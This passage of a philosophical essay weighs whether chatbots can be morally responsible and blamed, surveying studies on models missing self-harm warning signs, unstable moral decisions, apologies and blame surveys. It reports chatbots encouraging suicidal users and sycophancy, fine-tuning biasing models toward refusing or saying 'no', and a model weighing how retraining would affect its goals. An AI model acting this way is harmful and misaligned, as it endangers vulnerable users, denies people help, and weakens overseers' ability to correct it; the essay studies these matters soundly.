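| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

Many of the replies that fell short were still supportive. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71% of conversations, but it put the user's safety ahead of the task in only one of 270. When the signs appeared together, it put safety first in 31%.

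The user had the same troubles in both versions, and when the troubles came all at once, every model usually responded to them in some way. Four of the models therefore look a bit like Tony, who can recognise a reason in one setting but not in another. However, they may have noticed the signs but put the task first. Peart and colleagues point out that OpenAI tells its models in its published rules never to override what the user has asked for, while Anthropic asks its models in its guidelines to protect the user's interests. If GPT-5.5 was following OpenAI's rule, it may have recognised the reason but not acted on it. The researchers suggest testing this by giving one model each kind of instruction and comparing the results.

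The comparison may also exaggerate the models' failure. The researchers scored only the reply to message 21, so a chatbot that had suggested help at message 16 got no credit for it. They also tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions and extra safeguards that companies add to their products. The support workers knew that the scripts they were judging contained warning signs, and they might have missed some of those signs if they had been helping a real person cook dinner.

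Trained people do miss such patterns. Peart and colleagues cite six British reviews of domestic homicides in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. We wouldn't conclude that those practitioners had no control over their work. Someone can be generally able to respond to reasons and still miss some of them, especially when they are spread out.

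Subtle hints can't explain what happened to Adam Raine, though, if the messages his parents quote are representative, because he wrote openly about his plans and about wanting his parents to stop him. The length of the conversation may be more relevant. According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI has admitted that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. Adam's lasted for months, whereas the test conversations had 21 messages.

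### Do moral decisions follow the facts?

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested whether models' decisions change when something morally relevant changes, and stay the same when only the wording does. In one of their three scenarios, a model working in technical support must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. They worded the scenario in five ways and raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They collected 100 decisions from each of nine models for every combination of wording and price.

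To measure whether decisions moved consistently as the stakes rose, they divided the overall change in a model's decision rate by all the movement along the way. Leaving out a correction for chance, the score is

M = |last rate − first rate| ÷ (sum of the changes from each level to the next).

If a model recommends the upgrade in 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of cases as the price rises, M is 80/80, or 1. If the rates are 90%, 50%, 70%, 30% and 10%, M is 80/120, or about 0.67. Of the researchers' 27 pairs of a model and a scenario, 22 scored at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of cases at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. A high score doesn't always show that a model responds to the stakes, because a model that does the same thing at every level also scores 1.

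Wording affected the models' decisions far too much. Eight of the nine models each had at least one scenario in which paraphrasing the situation changed the decision rate by more than 50 percentage points. The largest difference, 99 points, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had responded so well to the price.

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations. A model might have a consistent moral policy but apply it unreliably, or it might have no policy beyond its reactions to particular wordings. Only a model with a consistent policy would have a standpoint it could fail to live up to. The researchers didn't test people on the same paraphrases, so we don't know how consistent a responsible adult would be.

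Other studies suggest that the kind of rewording matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed without any edits. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. By contrast, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

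Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that four models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did in dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. In a set of everyday dilemmas, this kind of rewording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7.

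A chatbot with this bias could tell a boy not to confide in his mother, or not to hide things from her, depending on which he asked about. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that researchers found the biases in the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but not in the version that had only been pretrained. Training the model to behave well as a chatbot apparently made its moral advice less consistent.

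The most encouraging results come from Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions such as emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat history. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Discerning What Matters*, arguing that tests with neatly packaged moral problems make models look more competent than they are.

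These findings can be consistent with the unstable decisions that Libert and colleagues observed. A model might recognise the same morally relevant features every time and still decide differently, which would be a failure of reactivity rather than receptivity. To check this, researchers would have to ask the same models for both the features and the decision, which they rarely do. *Position* (2026) cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, who found that evaluations of models' moral justifications don't test whether the reasoning supports the final decision.

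### Applying a formal definition to one reply

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition that researchers can apply to a single act. Someone who does *a* is responsible for an outcome *o* if both of these conditions hold:

1. **Causal condition.** Doing *a* caused *o*.
2. **Epistemic condition.** There was an alternative, *b*, such that, according to the agent's own beliefs, either
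   - P(*o* | do(*a*)) > P(*o* | do(*b*)), or
   - these probabilities are equal, but *a* was more likely than *b* to be a cause of *o*.

Beckers counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that guaranteed the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such links. There must also have been an alternative that would not have led to the outcome by the same route. If two assassins' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment, both shots caused the death. If the first bullet knocks him out of the way of the second, only the first shot did.

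In the earlier example, encouraging a user who was thinking of hurting himself, instead of referring him to a helpline, raised the risk of self-harm from 1% to 5%. Suppose that of every hundred such users, one will hurt himself whatever the reply, and four more will do so only if the chatbot encourages them. The chatbot encourages one of these users, and he hurts himself. The reply was a cause if he was one of the four, but the causal condition fails if he would have done it anyway and the reply played no part. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. If that is true, ChatGPT was not responsible for his death in this sense, but it would not follow that its messages were acceptable, just as the second assassin is still to blame for shooting.

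The chatbot meets the epistemic condition if it believes roughly what we have supposed, because 5% is more than 1%. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. In this example, the degree is

(0.05 − 0.01) + α(0.04 − 0) = 0.04(1 + α),

where α is the importance we give to causing the outcome as opposed to making it more likely. The second part of the epistemic condition covers a chatbot that thinks the user will certainly hurt himself whatever it writes. It would still be responsible if its reply was a cause and it could have replied in a way that was less likely to be one. Without this clause, every member of a firing squad could escape responsibility by pointing out that the others would have fired.

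Beckers assumes without argument that AI systems have control, and he counts any act that results from a program running correctly as under the system's control. Raine's parents say that ChatGPT was working as designed, which would put its messages under its own control. Oddly, if the messages instead resulted from a failure of its safeguards, they might not count as its acts. Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame and leaves blame for later work, so a chatbot could meet his definition without being morally responsible in the sense of deserving blame.

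### Knowing and caring

A chatbot that estimates the danger correctly may still not understand why it matters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. When a model answers a moral question well, it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned about it or reproduced patterns from its training data. The paper adds that current models lack moral competence if that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Using this list to show that chatbots aren't responsible would be circular, because it includes responsibility, but chatbots may well lack concern for others.

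Psychopaths, as people usually describe them, know that others consider cruelty wrong but feel little guilt or sympathy. Philosophers disagree about whether they deserve blame. David Shoemaker has argued that they aren't accountable, because they can't see other people's interests as reasons. Todd and Tognazzini reach a similar verdict about a hypothetical man who is blind to everyone's pain but recognises every other kind of reason. They think he isn't responsible for hitting someone if her pain was the only reason not to. Matthew Talbert disagrees. He thinks a psychopath who hurts a woman for fun treats her suffering as unimportant, and she can resent this even if he was never able to care.

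On Shoemaker's view, a chatbot would have an excuse if it knew its encouragement was wrong but could not take the user's welfare as a reason to act differently. On Talbert's view, it might still deserve blame, but only if it put something else ahead of the user's welfare. It might do that if it encouraged people in order to win their approval. If it had merely learned to agree with people, it would be harder to accuse of disregarding anyone.

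Young children often care about hurting others without understanding what will hurt them. A four-year-old may push her brother off the bed with no idea that it will hurt him, then burst into tears when she sees that it has. Courtenage (2023) says in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that we excuse children because they don't fully understand harm. This excuse doesn't fit a chatbot that can describe the harm in detail.

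In some cases, caring seems to matter more than having the right moral beliefs. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes doing so is wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity. A chatbot, by contrast, might have all the right moral beliefs but no concern for anyone.

If concern has to be felt, only a conscious chatbot can have it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a requirement that researchers could test without settling whether chatbots are conscious. He distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. Someone who never lies only because the chance never arises conforms to the norm of honesty without being committed to it. A person who is committed to honesty may occasionally lie, but she accepts criticism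 for it and tries to do better.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it can change its methods to keep performing as well as possible when its own limitations change. An exhausted nurse who is committed to her patients' safety might start checking every dose twice. A chatbot committed to a user's safety would need to compensate as a long conversation made it less reliable, for example by rereading the user's earlier messages. The chatbots in the study by Peart and colleagues could access every earlier message, but most of them did much worse when the warning signs were spread out. This suggests any commitment they had was weak. However, the requirement may be too easy to meet, because a phone also changes how it works when its battery runs low, and we don't think a phone is committed to anything.

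### A character that a company installed

Even a chatbot that responded to reasons and cared about people might have an excuse, because a company gave it the character it acts from. Courtenage compares machines to victims of hidden manipulation. Suppose someone secretly alters your mind so that you can't conceive of doing anything except harming your neighbour. Nobody forces you to act on your desires, but the manipulator created them. Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control". Courtenage thinks a machine is always in this position, because its designers determine what it wants and how it chooses.

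He doesn't think randomness helps, since the designers also decided that the machine should follow a random draw. He doesn't think it helps if a machine can rewrite its own code either, because it would evaluate the changes by standards that came from the original design. Companies are also designed, but he exempts them because they consist partly of people, who can bring in their own values.

The argument fits a face-recognition program better than a chatbot. Engineers train a chatbot on text by millions of people and then reward some replies more than others, rather than writing down its desires, and the result often surprises them. The researchers who traced the bias towards "no" to chatbot training don't suggest that anyone wanted it. Courtenage himself allows that a sufficiently general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, such as a robot that has the goal of making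 people happy and has to learn for itself how to do so. A chatbot trained to be helpful is fairly similar.

Human upbringing raises the same difficulty. Parents and teachers shape children's values on purpose, often before the children can question them, but the children become responsible adults. Courtenage cites Garnett's view that people can be free enough to be responsible as long as others' influence on them stays below some threshold. Still, a girl raised by her parents to cheat also meets other children, teachers and the people she cheats, and she can change as a result. A model doesn't normally learn from the people it has harmed unless the company trains it again.

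Alfred Mele's examples help identify what matters about an agent's history. Beth is an easy-going philosopher until brainwashers secretly replace her values overnight with those of a hard-working colleague. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does on her first morning as a workaholic, although her colleague is responsible for doing the same things. In another example, a goddess who can predict the future assembles a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up and reflects on his values like anyone else. Some philosophers deny that he is responsible. Others reply that he is no less free than any other person in a world where earlier events determine everything.

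A newly trained chatbot is more like Ernie than Beth, because it had no settled character for the company to replace. The case for holding it responsible may even be stronger than the case for holding Ernie responsible, since nobody planned the particular messages that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine. But a company that changes a companion chatbot's personality in an update does something similar to what the brainwashers did to Beth, and so does a user who pushes a cautious chatbot into a ruthless role.

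Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is a more serious obstacle. A company can train a chatbot to write that it takes full responsibility for its words, but the chatbot might write this only because training rewarded it. To own the mechanism that produces its words, the chatbot would have to conclude from good evidence that its choices affect people and that those people can fairly hold it to account. A chatbot that learned how its advice had affected users and changed its advice as a result would come closer to meeting this condition.

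### The case that chatbots qualify

The blogger timfduffy, in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, argues that some models already meet most or all of the conditions for moral responsibility. These models consider reasons, and a good argument can change their minds. When someone asks about a quarrel, they weigh the interests of the other people involved without being told to. They may also have about as much free will as people do. A person's actions result from genes, environment and chance, while a model's result from the numbers learned in training, the text it is given and chance. If poor training leaves a model less able to respond to moral reasons, it is less accountable, as a person with similar limitations would be.

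Timfduffy also thinks that treating models as responsible could make them behave better. Parents do something similar when they treat a child as slightly more responsible than she is. Timfduffy suggests that the individual instance of a model is responsible, since one instance normally has no information about what another has done. The post doesn't recommend punishing the instance or the model.

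Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, defends a similar view from compatibilism, the position that people can act freely even if earlier events determine what they do. Porter's definition of free will draws on Daniel Dennett and requires a system to deliberate, act consistently with its values, adjust to new reasons, and notice and resolve conflicts between its values and its decisions. Porter gave models moral dilemmas with random sampling turned off, then introduced personal relationships and social pressure. The models revised their decisions in response to new information and to inconsistencies in what they had said, which Porter takes as evidence of moral agency and a degree of free will.

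The experiment doesn't distinguish responding to reasons from giving in to pressure. Porter predicted that models would adjust their judgments under social pressure, and said that unchanging judgments would refute the hypothesis. But a sycophantic chatbot would also change its judgment, while someone with firm principles might not. Porter also describes the conflict in the last requirement as psychological discomfort, and a revised answer doesn't show that a model felt any. Timfduffy's claim that models yield to good arguments also needs evidence that they resist bad ones.

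*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, an online post, questions whether evidence about reasoning can settle whether a chatbot is responsible. Before language models, anything that could give reasons for what it did could also be held responsible, so nobody had to check whether one guaranteed the other. Models may be able to give reasons without being responsible. This is a good reason to consider what tests designed for people measure before applying them to models, but it doesn't identify what a reasoning model would still lack.

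The affirmative case is more convincing when it relies on the better results in the recent experiments. Claude Opus 5 met the support workers' standard in 87% of conversations where the warning signs were spread out. Fischer and Ravizza don't require perfection, and a person who did as well would normally count as having control over her work. If accountability varies with ability, as timfduffy proposes, GPT-5.5 would have a better excuse than Claude Opus 5 for missing the same signs. Similarly, an untrained crisis-line volunteer who misses a caller's distress deserves less blame than an experienced nurse would, and we would also want to know who had put him in that role.

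## Whether blaming a chatbot makes sense

If a stranger treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will probably resent him only if he did it out of contempt. The example comes from "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), an essay by P. F. Strawson that has shaped most later work on blame. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for the feelings with which people respond to one another's good or ill will. They include gratitude, forgiveness, resentment when people wrong us, indignation when they wrong somebody else, and guilt when we do wrong ourselves.

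Some excuses show that there was no ill will, for example that the stranger didn't see your hand or that someone pushed him. He is still a person you could resent another time. Other excuses concern the person himself, for example that he is two years old or having a psychotic episode. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude. We think about how to manage, treat or train him, and we may pity, fear or even love him, but we don't hold his insults against him. When we take the participant attitude instead, we make demands of someone and accept that he can make demands of us.

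Chatbot users often behave like participants. They thank the chatbot, argue with it and complain about its tone. An engineer who reads the same conversation to find out why a safeguard failed takes the objective attitude. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) notes that agent-like systems may frustrate us when they don't meet our expectations. But a jammed printer can frustrate us too, whereas resentment is a response to ill will or a lack of regard. Explaining how a chatbot produces its messages isn't enough to show that resenting it would be a mistake. Strawson thought we would have no reason to give up resenting people even if we learned that earlier events determine everything they do.

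### What blame could achieve

Instead of asking whether AI systems deserve blame, Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what blaming them would achieve. Their article, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, is about systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. Toddlers and many animals also fit this description, so it leaves open whether such a system can deserve blame. They count many responses as blame, including open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online. In outline, they argue:

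1. Blame does several valuable things.
2. If blaming a new kind of thing would still do enough of them, we have some reason to blame it.
3. Blaming AI systems would do enough of them.
4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems.

This is what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh. The conclusion also depends heavily on which purposes of blame matter:

| What blame can do | Verdict of Altehenger and Menges on AI systems |
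|---|---|
| Make the guilty suffer | Probably impossible, because blame can't hurt them |
| Change future conduct | Possible if they can learn from blame |
| Start a conversation about the wrong | Possible, at least among the people who discuss it |
| Protest | Possible even if the system doesn't understand |
| Show others what one stands for | Possible for the same reason |
| Adjust a relationship | Possible if the relationship has standards that the system can break |

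Someone who thinks the point of blame is to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve will see little reason to blame a chatbot. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems have painful experiences, or desires that blame would generally frustrate. They also reject the idea that a guilty person's suffering is good in itself.

Blame could change a system's conduct if a human supervisor reviewed complaints and adjusted the system, or if the system learned from complaints directly. Unlike people, a well-designed system wouldn't give in to temptation after learning to behave better, or respond to blame by blaming someone else. But training on users' reactions already encourages sycophancy. If Sarai had told Chail that it couldn't love an assassin, he might well have blamed it, and a chatbot that learned from his blame would have become even more agreeable. It would have been better for the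 chatbot to learn from his family's blame, but they would have blamed it only after his arrest.

If blame is meant to call for an answer, its target must be able to give one. Altehenger and Menges think that even ChatGPT can't explain or justify how it came to a decision. But they point out that people still discuss the wrongs of slaveholders and Nazis who are no longer alive to answer. The discussion helps the living understand what was wrong and how to act differently, and people could discuss what a chatbot did for the same reasons.

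Protest requires even less of its target. Suppose a self-driving car puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who protests is standing up for her own safety, whether or not the car can understand her. She also shows bystanders that she cares about other people's lives.

The idea that blame adjusts relationships comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Altehenger and Menges imagine that an AI system replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, and neglects the staff plan while it looks for bargains online. The household stops relying on it, as an employer might take the job away from a careless butler. A user who stops confiding in a companion chatbot after it praises a cruel plan would be doing something similar. But people also stop relying on a broken thermometer without blaming it. The user would be blaming the chatbot only if she thought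 it had let her down as well as become useless.

### Blaming something that isn't blameworthy

The comparison with slaveholders and Nazis has a similar weakness. They can't answer us now, but they were responsible for what they did, and we protest against the contempt they showed for other people. If an earthquake had killed the same number, we would mourn the dead, but we wouldn't protest against the earthquake. So protest seems to need a target that did wrong, even if that target may not have to be able to hear it. If the car carries out priorities that its makers chose or carelessly allowed, the pedestrian has better reason to protest against the makers than against the car.

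Altehenger and Menges offer a reason to blame AI systems without trying to show that they are blameworthy. They accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target deserves it. But they argue that blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts her, so this objection doesn't apply to AI systems if blame can't hurt them.

Blaming a chatbot could still hurt other people's interests by letting the real culprit escape. Altehenger and Menges give three replies. In such cases, that harm may outweigh the reason to blame the system. Sometimes there may be no other culprit. And sometimes the culprit isn't there when someone needs support. For example, a girl who sees a chatbot telling her friend that nobody else cares about him might type "That's a horrible thing to say". Her friend would learn at once that she was on his side, which a letter to the company would not achieve.

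That is a good reason to speak up, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot deserves what she says. If a dictator threatened to imprison you unless you admired him, the threat would give you a reason to admire him without making him any more admirable. Likewise, blaming a chatbot could be useful even if the blame isn't deserved. In the cases of Chail, Setzer and Raine, there was also a company that people could identify and question, so the reasons for blaming the chatbot instead are weak.

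### Guilt without feeling

People who blame a friend to her face usually want more than a change in her behaviour. They want her to see what she did and feel bad about it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker takes this to be the main aim of such blame. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* goes further and argues that praise, censure and punishment are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Applied to chatbots, the argument is roughly:

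1. Blame is fitting only towards something that can feel guilt.
2. Only a conscious being can feel guilt.
3. So if chatbots aren't conscious, blaming them isn't fitting.

Semler (2025) discusses the popular view that people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing, which the philosopher George Sher calls the "searchlight view". The case of Randy's forgotten bourbon counts against this view. But Randy can feel guilty once he remembers, so his case doesn't show that something without any experience could be responsible.

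Someone can be blameworthy without feeling guilty on the particular occasion. If a man took a pill that blocked guilt for an evening and then cheated his sister, we would blame him at least as much. A harder case is a duplicate of Michelle Carter that processes information exactly as she does but has no experiences. It understands what Conrad Roy writes, weighs his life against whatever it wants and tells him to get back in the truck. If resentment responds to how someone weighs other people's interests, resenting the duplicate seems fitting. But if blame is a demand for painful remorse, the duplicate can't meet it, even though it would say it was sorry and might never do such a thing again.

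Responsibility without consciousness isn't a contradiction. Many philosophers already accept it for companies, which they think can deserve blame without feeling anything. But a company has employees who can feel guilty about what they did together, and a chatbot has no members who could. A defender of chatbot responsibility could define guilt by its effects, which are that people admit a wrong, try to repair it and avoid repeating it. A system might have a state with these effects without feeling anything. The dispute is then about whether the pain is an essential part of guilt or just the way guilt motivates human beings.

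Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that reactive attitudes such as love could be fitting toward sophisticated AI systems even if those systems lacked consciousness. But people love newborn babies without holding them responsible for anything, so an argument about love would need a further step to show that resentment is fitting too.

Consciousness is also a problem for the case for extending blame to AI systems. Altehenger and Menges think blaming these systems is harmless partly because they don't have painful experiences. But if guilt has to hurt, systems without painful experiences can't feel it, and blaming them can never be fully fitting. If chatbots turned out to be conscious, they might be able to feel guilt, but blaming them without good grounds could be as unfair as blaming an innocent person.

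### Why a chatbot's apology may be empty

Chatbots often apologise, but Magnus and colleagues argue that they can't truly do so. They illustrate this with an exchange in which a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers a few days earlier had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, but it had to ask what the question had been about.

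Magnus and colleagues begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's idea of a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of such an apology, including establishing what happened, accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principle violated, feeling sorrow and committing oneself to not doing it again. A rote apology, such as a recorded apology to callers on hold, has hardly any of them. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology that lacks some features isn't necessarily fake. They therefore add arguments about what a speaker must be able to do.

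Apologising is a speech act that requires the speaker to regard the wrong as her own. A chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people have often written it, and Magnus and colleagues argue that repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't produce thoughts about oneself. If you hear someone say "I am angry", for example, you conclude that she is angry, not that you are. They are right that copying isn't enough, but children also learn to say sorry by copying adults, long before they mean it. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a system that started by copying could go further.

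Magnus and colleagues also argue that a chatbot can't make a morally meaningful apology. If you accept a friend's apology, you treat her as able to make a commitment and keep it. Many chatbots retain nothing once the user closes the window, and Magnus and colleagues think chatbots in general can't make plans or maintain long relationships. Products with saved memories weaken this point. A stronger reason to doubt a chatbot's apology is that chatbots often apologise for things they didn't do, simply because the user complains. A person who apologised for whatever you accused her of wouldn't be accepting responsibility for anything. Even a chatbot with a perfect memory couldn't guarantee that it would behave differently, because the company might change the model the next day.

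Mallory thinks people play a game of make-believe with chatbots, which can explain why it is useful to pretend that chatbots make statements. Magnus and colleagues compare this to using Orion's belt to find your way around the night sky. You don't have to believe in a giant hunter, because the story helps you find real stars. But they argue that pretending a chatbot's apology is real only tells you more about the imaginary character. They allow that apologies could give users information about what had happened if chatbots apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when they had done nothing wrong, though there would still be no remorse behind them.

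Users have preferences about chatbots' apologies. In an experiment reported in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a reference or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who wanted to be an engineer. They then chose between pairs of apologies. Overall, they preferred apologies that explained the mistake to those that expressed sympathy, and liked a bare "I'm sorry" least. For the gender-biased career suggestions, they preferred sympathy, and some thought the explanation, which mentioned training data, sounded like an excuse. For the invented reference, they had no clear preference.

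The same people rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions and the consequences at an average of only 2.53 out of 7. Many explained that chatbots were just code or that humans were in charge. People can evidently prefer a warm or informative apology without thinking that the chatbot has anything to be sorry for. The mistakes were minor and the chatbot corrected each one immediately, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much an apology would mean to a bereaved family.

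### Retraining, restricting and withdrawing a model

Wrongdoers can also face sanctions. Philosophers usually understand punishment as deliberately imposing something unwelcome on someone for a wrong and condemning what he did. Correction is meant to improve future conduct, and repair is meant to benefit the person he wronged.

Engineers who retrain a model so that it stops encouraging suicide are correcting it, and they would do this whether or not they thought it deserved blame. A model without experiences or interests has nothing to lose from retraining, but a model with goals of its own might. GLM-5.3 sometimes considered how training would affect its future behaviour, and a model that wanted to keep its goals could treat retraining as a setback. Retraining would then resemble punishment in that respect, but it would not be punishment if the engineers were only trying to fix a fault.

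Restricting a model, for instance by barring teenagers from its companion personas, is more like muzzling a dog that bites, but it can also express blame. Altehenger and Menges cite Scanlon's example of a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident. Revoking the licence protects passengers, but it also withdraws the trust people would normally give the company.

Withdrawing a model would prevent it from doing further harm. It would be a poorly targeted punishment, though, because the same model may have produced thousands of other companions that never encouraged anyone to do anything wrong. If the persona is the agent, withdrawing the model to punish Sarai would also remove those other personas. Withdrawal may well punish the company, however, by losing it money and damaging its reputation.

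None of these measures helps the victim unless somebody makes them part of an attempt to put things right. A company might tell a family what went wrong, compensate them and retrain the model so that the same thing doesn't happen to another child. The philosopher Christian List has suggested backing AI systems with assets, guarantees or insurance so that they or their legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. But somebody would have to supply the money, and the model would not feel the loss.

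### What victims lose

Suppose a friend helps your son hide how ill he is. You are furious at first, but you may forgive the friend if you learn that he promised secrecy in a panic, or resent him more if you learn that he found it exciting. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that an important part of making sense of harm is adjusting our reactive attitudes like this as we learn about people's motives and character.

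AI systems can make it harder for people to make sense of a harm. A parent who reads months of chat logs may find a hundred messages urging her son to get help and others that helped him conceal his plans. If a person had written them, she could ask which ones showed what he really wanted, but for a chatbot there may be no answer. She may not know whether to keep resenting it, forgive it or stop thinking of it as someone who could have cared. Rebera calls this hermeneutic harm, a secondary harm that comes from being unable to make sense of the original one.

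He thinks this can happen whether or not AI creates responsibility gaps. *Hidden risks* adds that it doesn't depend on a flawed design, biased data or misuse. Suing the company may therefore help a family without fully meeting this need. An executive's negligence could explain why the product was unsafe, but the most hurtful messages may be the ones that sounded like they came from a friend. Explaining how the model produced them might help, but people can understand exactly how something happened and still not be able to come to terms with it.

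Victims' need for something to blame doesn't make a chatbot a fitting target, just as grief after an earthquake doesn't make the earth guilty. But telling them to stop being angry with the chatbot may take away an outlet for their anger without giving them another.

### How people assign blame

Philosophers have often assumed that blaming a machine would strike most people as absurd. Stuart and Kneer tested this in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Each participant read one version of the story, in which Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions people became seriously ill, while in others heavy rain prevented any harm.

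People judged the act about equally wrong whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. They assigned more blame if Jarvis knew about the danger, and that knowledge mattered much more than whether Jarvis was a robot. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, knowledge scored 0.22 and the type of agent 0.04. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious descriptions, such as saying the robot "had information" about the pollution, people were still willing to say it knew.

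They did blame the robot less than the employee or the company when people fell ill. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when it caused harm than when rain prevented the harm, though this difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger and not quite significant when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people start looking for a human they can hold to account. They also warn that if people blame a system less when it does harm, and the system learns from blame, it could learn to choose actions that are more likely to do harm.

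In a later survey that included chatbots, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 2025) showed each of 975 Americans short descriptions and pictures of 13 things from a set of 26. To measure moral agency, they asked how wrong it would be for each thing to harm someone and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Replika, the app Chail used, scored higher than every animal except a chimpanzee, and a self-driving Tesla scored about the same as the chimpanzee. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation and an adult human.

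The participants attributed some moral agency to ChatGPT, even though they thought it was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But people who attributed more feeling to an AI system also tended to attribute more moral agency to it, even after accounting for how capable they thought it was of planning and self-control. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't fully separate blaming a system from blaming the people who make or run it. People may also react differently to a two-sentence description of a system than they would after months of conversation with it.

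Petersen and Almor, in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, asked about the system, its maker and its users separately. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous cure for a cold put several people in hospital and left one dead. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students gave the company an average of 70.6 for responsibility, the AI 49.5 and the patients 42.4. The average for the AI hides sharp disagreement, since the most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100. Students who had more experience with AI held it less responsible:

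| Experience with AI | The AI | The company | The patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 59.6 | 70.1 | 45.2 |
| Second quarter | 54.1 | 69.7 | 33.6 |
| Third quarter | 49.9 | 76.8 | 43.8 |
| Highest quarter | 33.8 | 65.9 | 47.3 |

Half the students read that Dr. A.I. "made an error", and the rest read that Dr. A.I. had generated a recommendation. Petersen and Almor conclude that describing the AI as an agent led less experienced students to hold it more responsible, and led students in general to hold the company less responsible. If they are right, the worry that blaming chatbots protects companies is justified, and even the way newspapers describe chatbots could affect whom readers blame. But the evidence is weak. These effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for experience. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher with the agent wording,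 at 72.1 against 69.3, and the averages for the AI were almost identical.

Studies like these can't settle whether blame is fitting, because common reactions can be mistaken. Many people are afraid of spiders that can't hurt them. Resentment toward a chatbot can be mistaken in the same way if the chatbot was incapable of regard for anyone. And if a change of wording alters how much responsibility people assign, some of their judgments must be wrong, because Dr. A.I. did the same thing in both stories.

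Some of Strawson's followers would give the surveys more weight. They think that being responsible depends on our practices of holding people responsible, not on any deeper fact. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon identify the significance of reactive attitudes as one of the main unresolved questions in the debate about AI. But a practice includes more than first reactions to a story. It also includes the excuses people accept and their reasons for later dropping their resentment. Students who read the same few sentences give an AI 0, 50 or 100 for responsibility, so philosophers do not yet have a settled practice to appeal to.

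## How responsibility divides between users and companies

In the story about Dr. A.I. and the dangerous cold cure, the students also held the patients partly responsible, presumably because nobody forced them to take the cure. The users in the real cases also did things that no chatbot could do for them. Their share of the responsibility depends on how free and well informed they were, while the company's depends mostly on what it could have foreseen and prevented.

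### When a choice is the user's own

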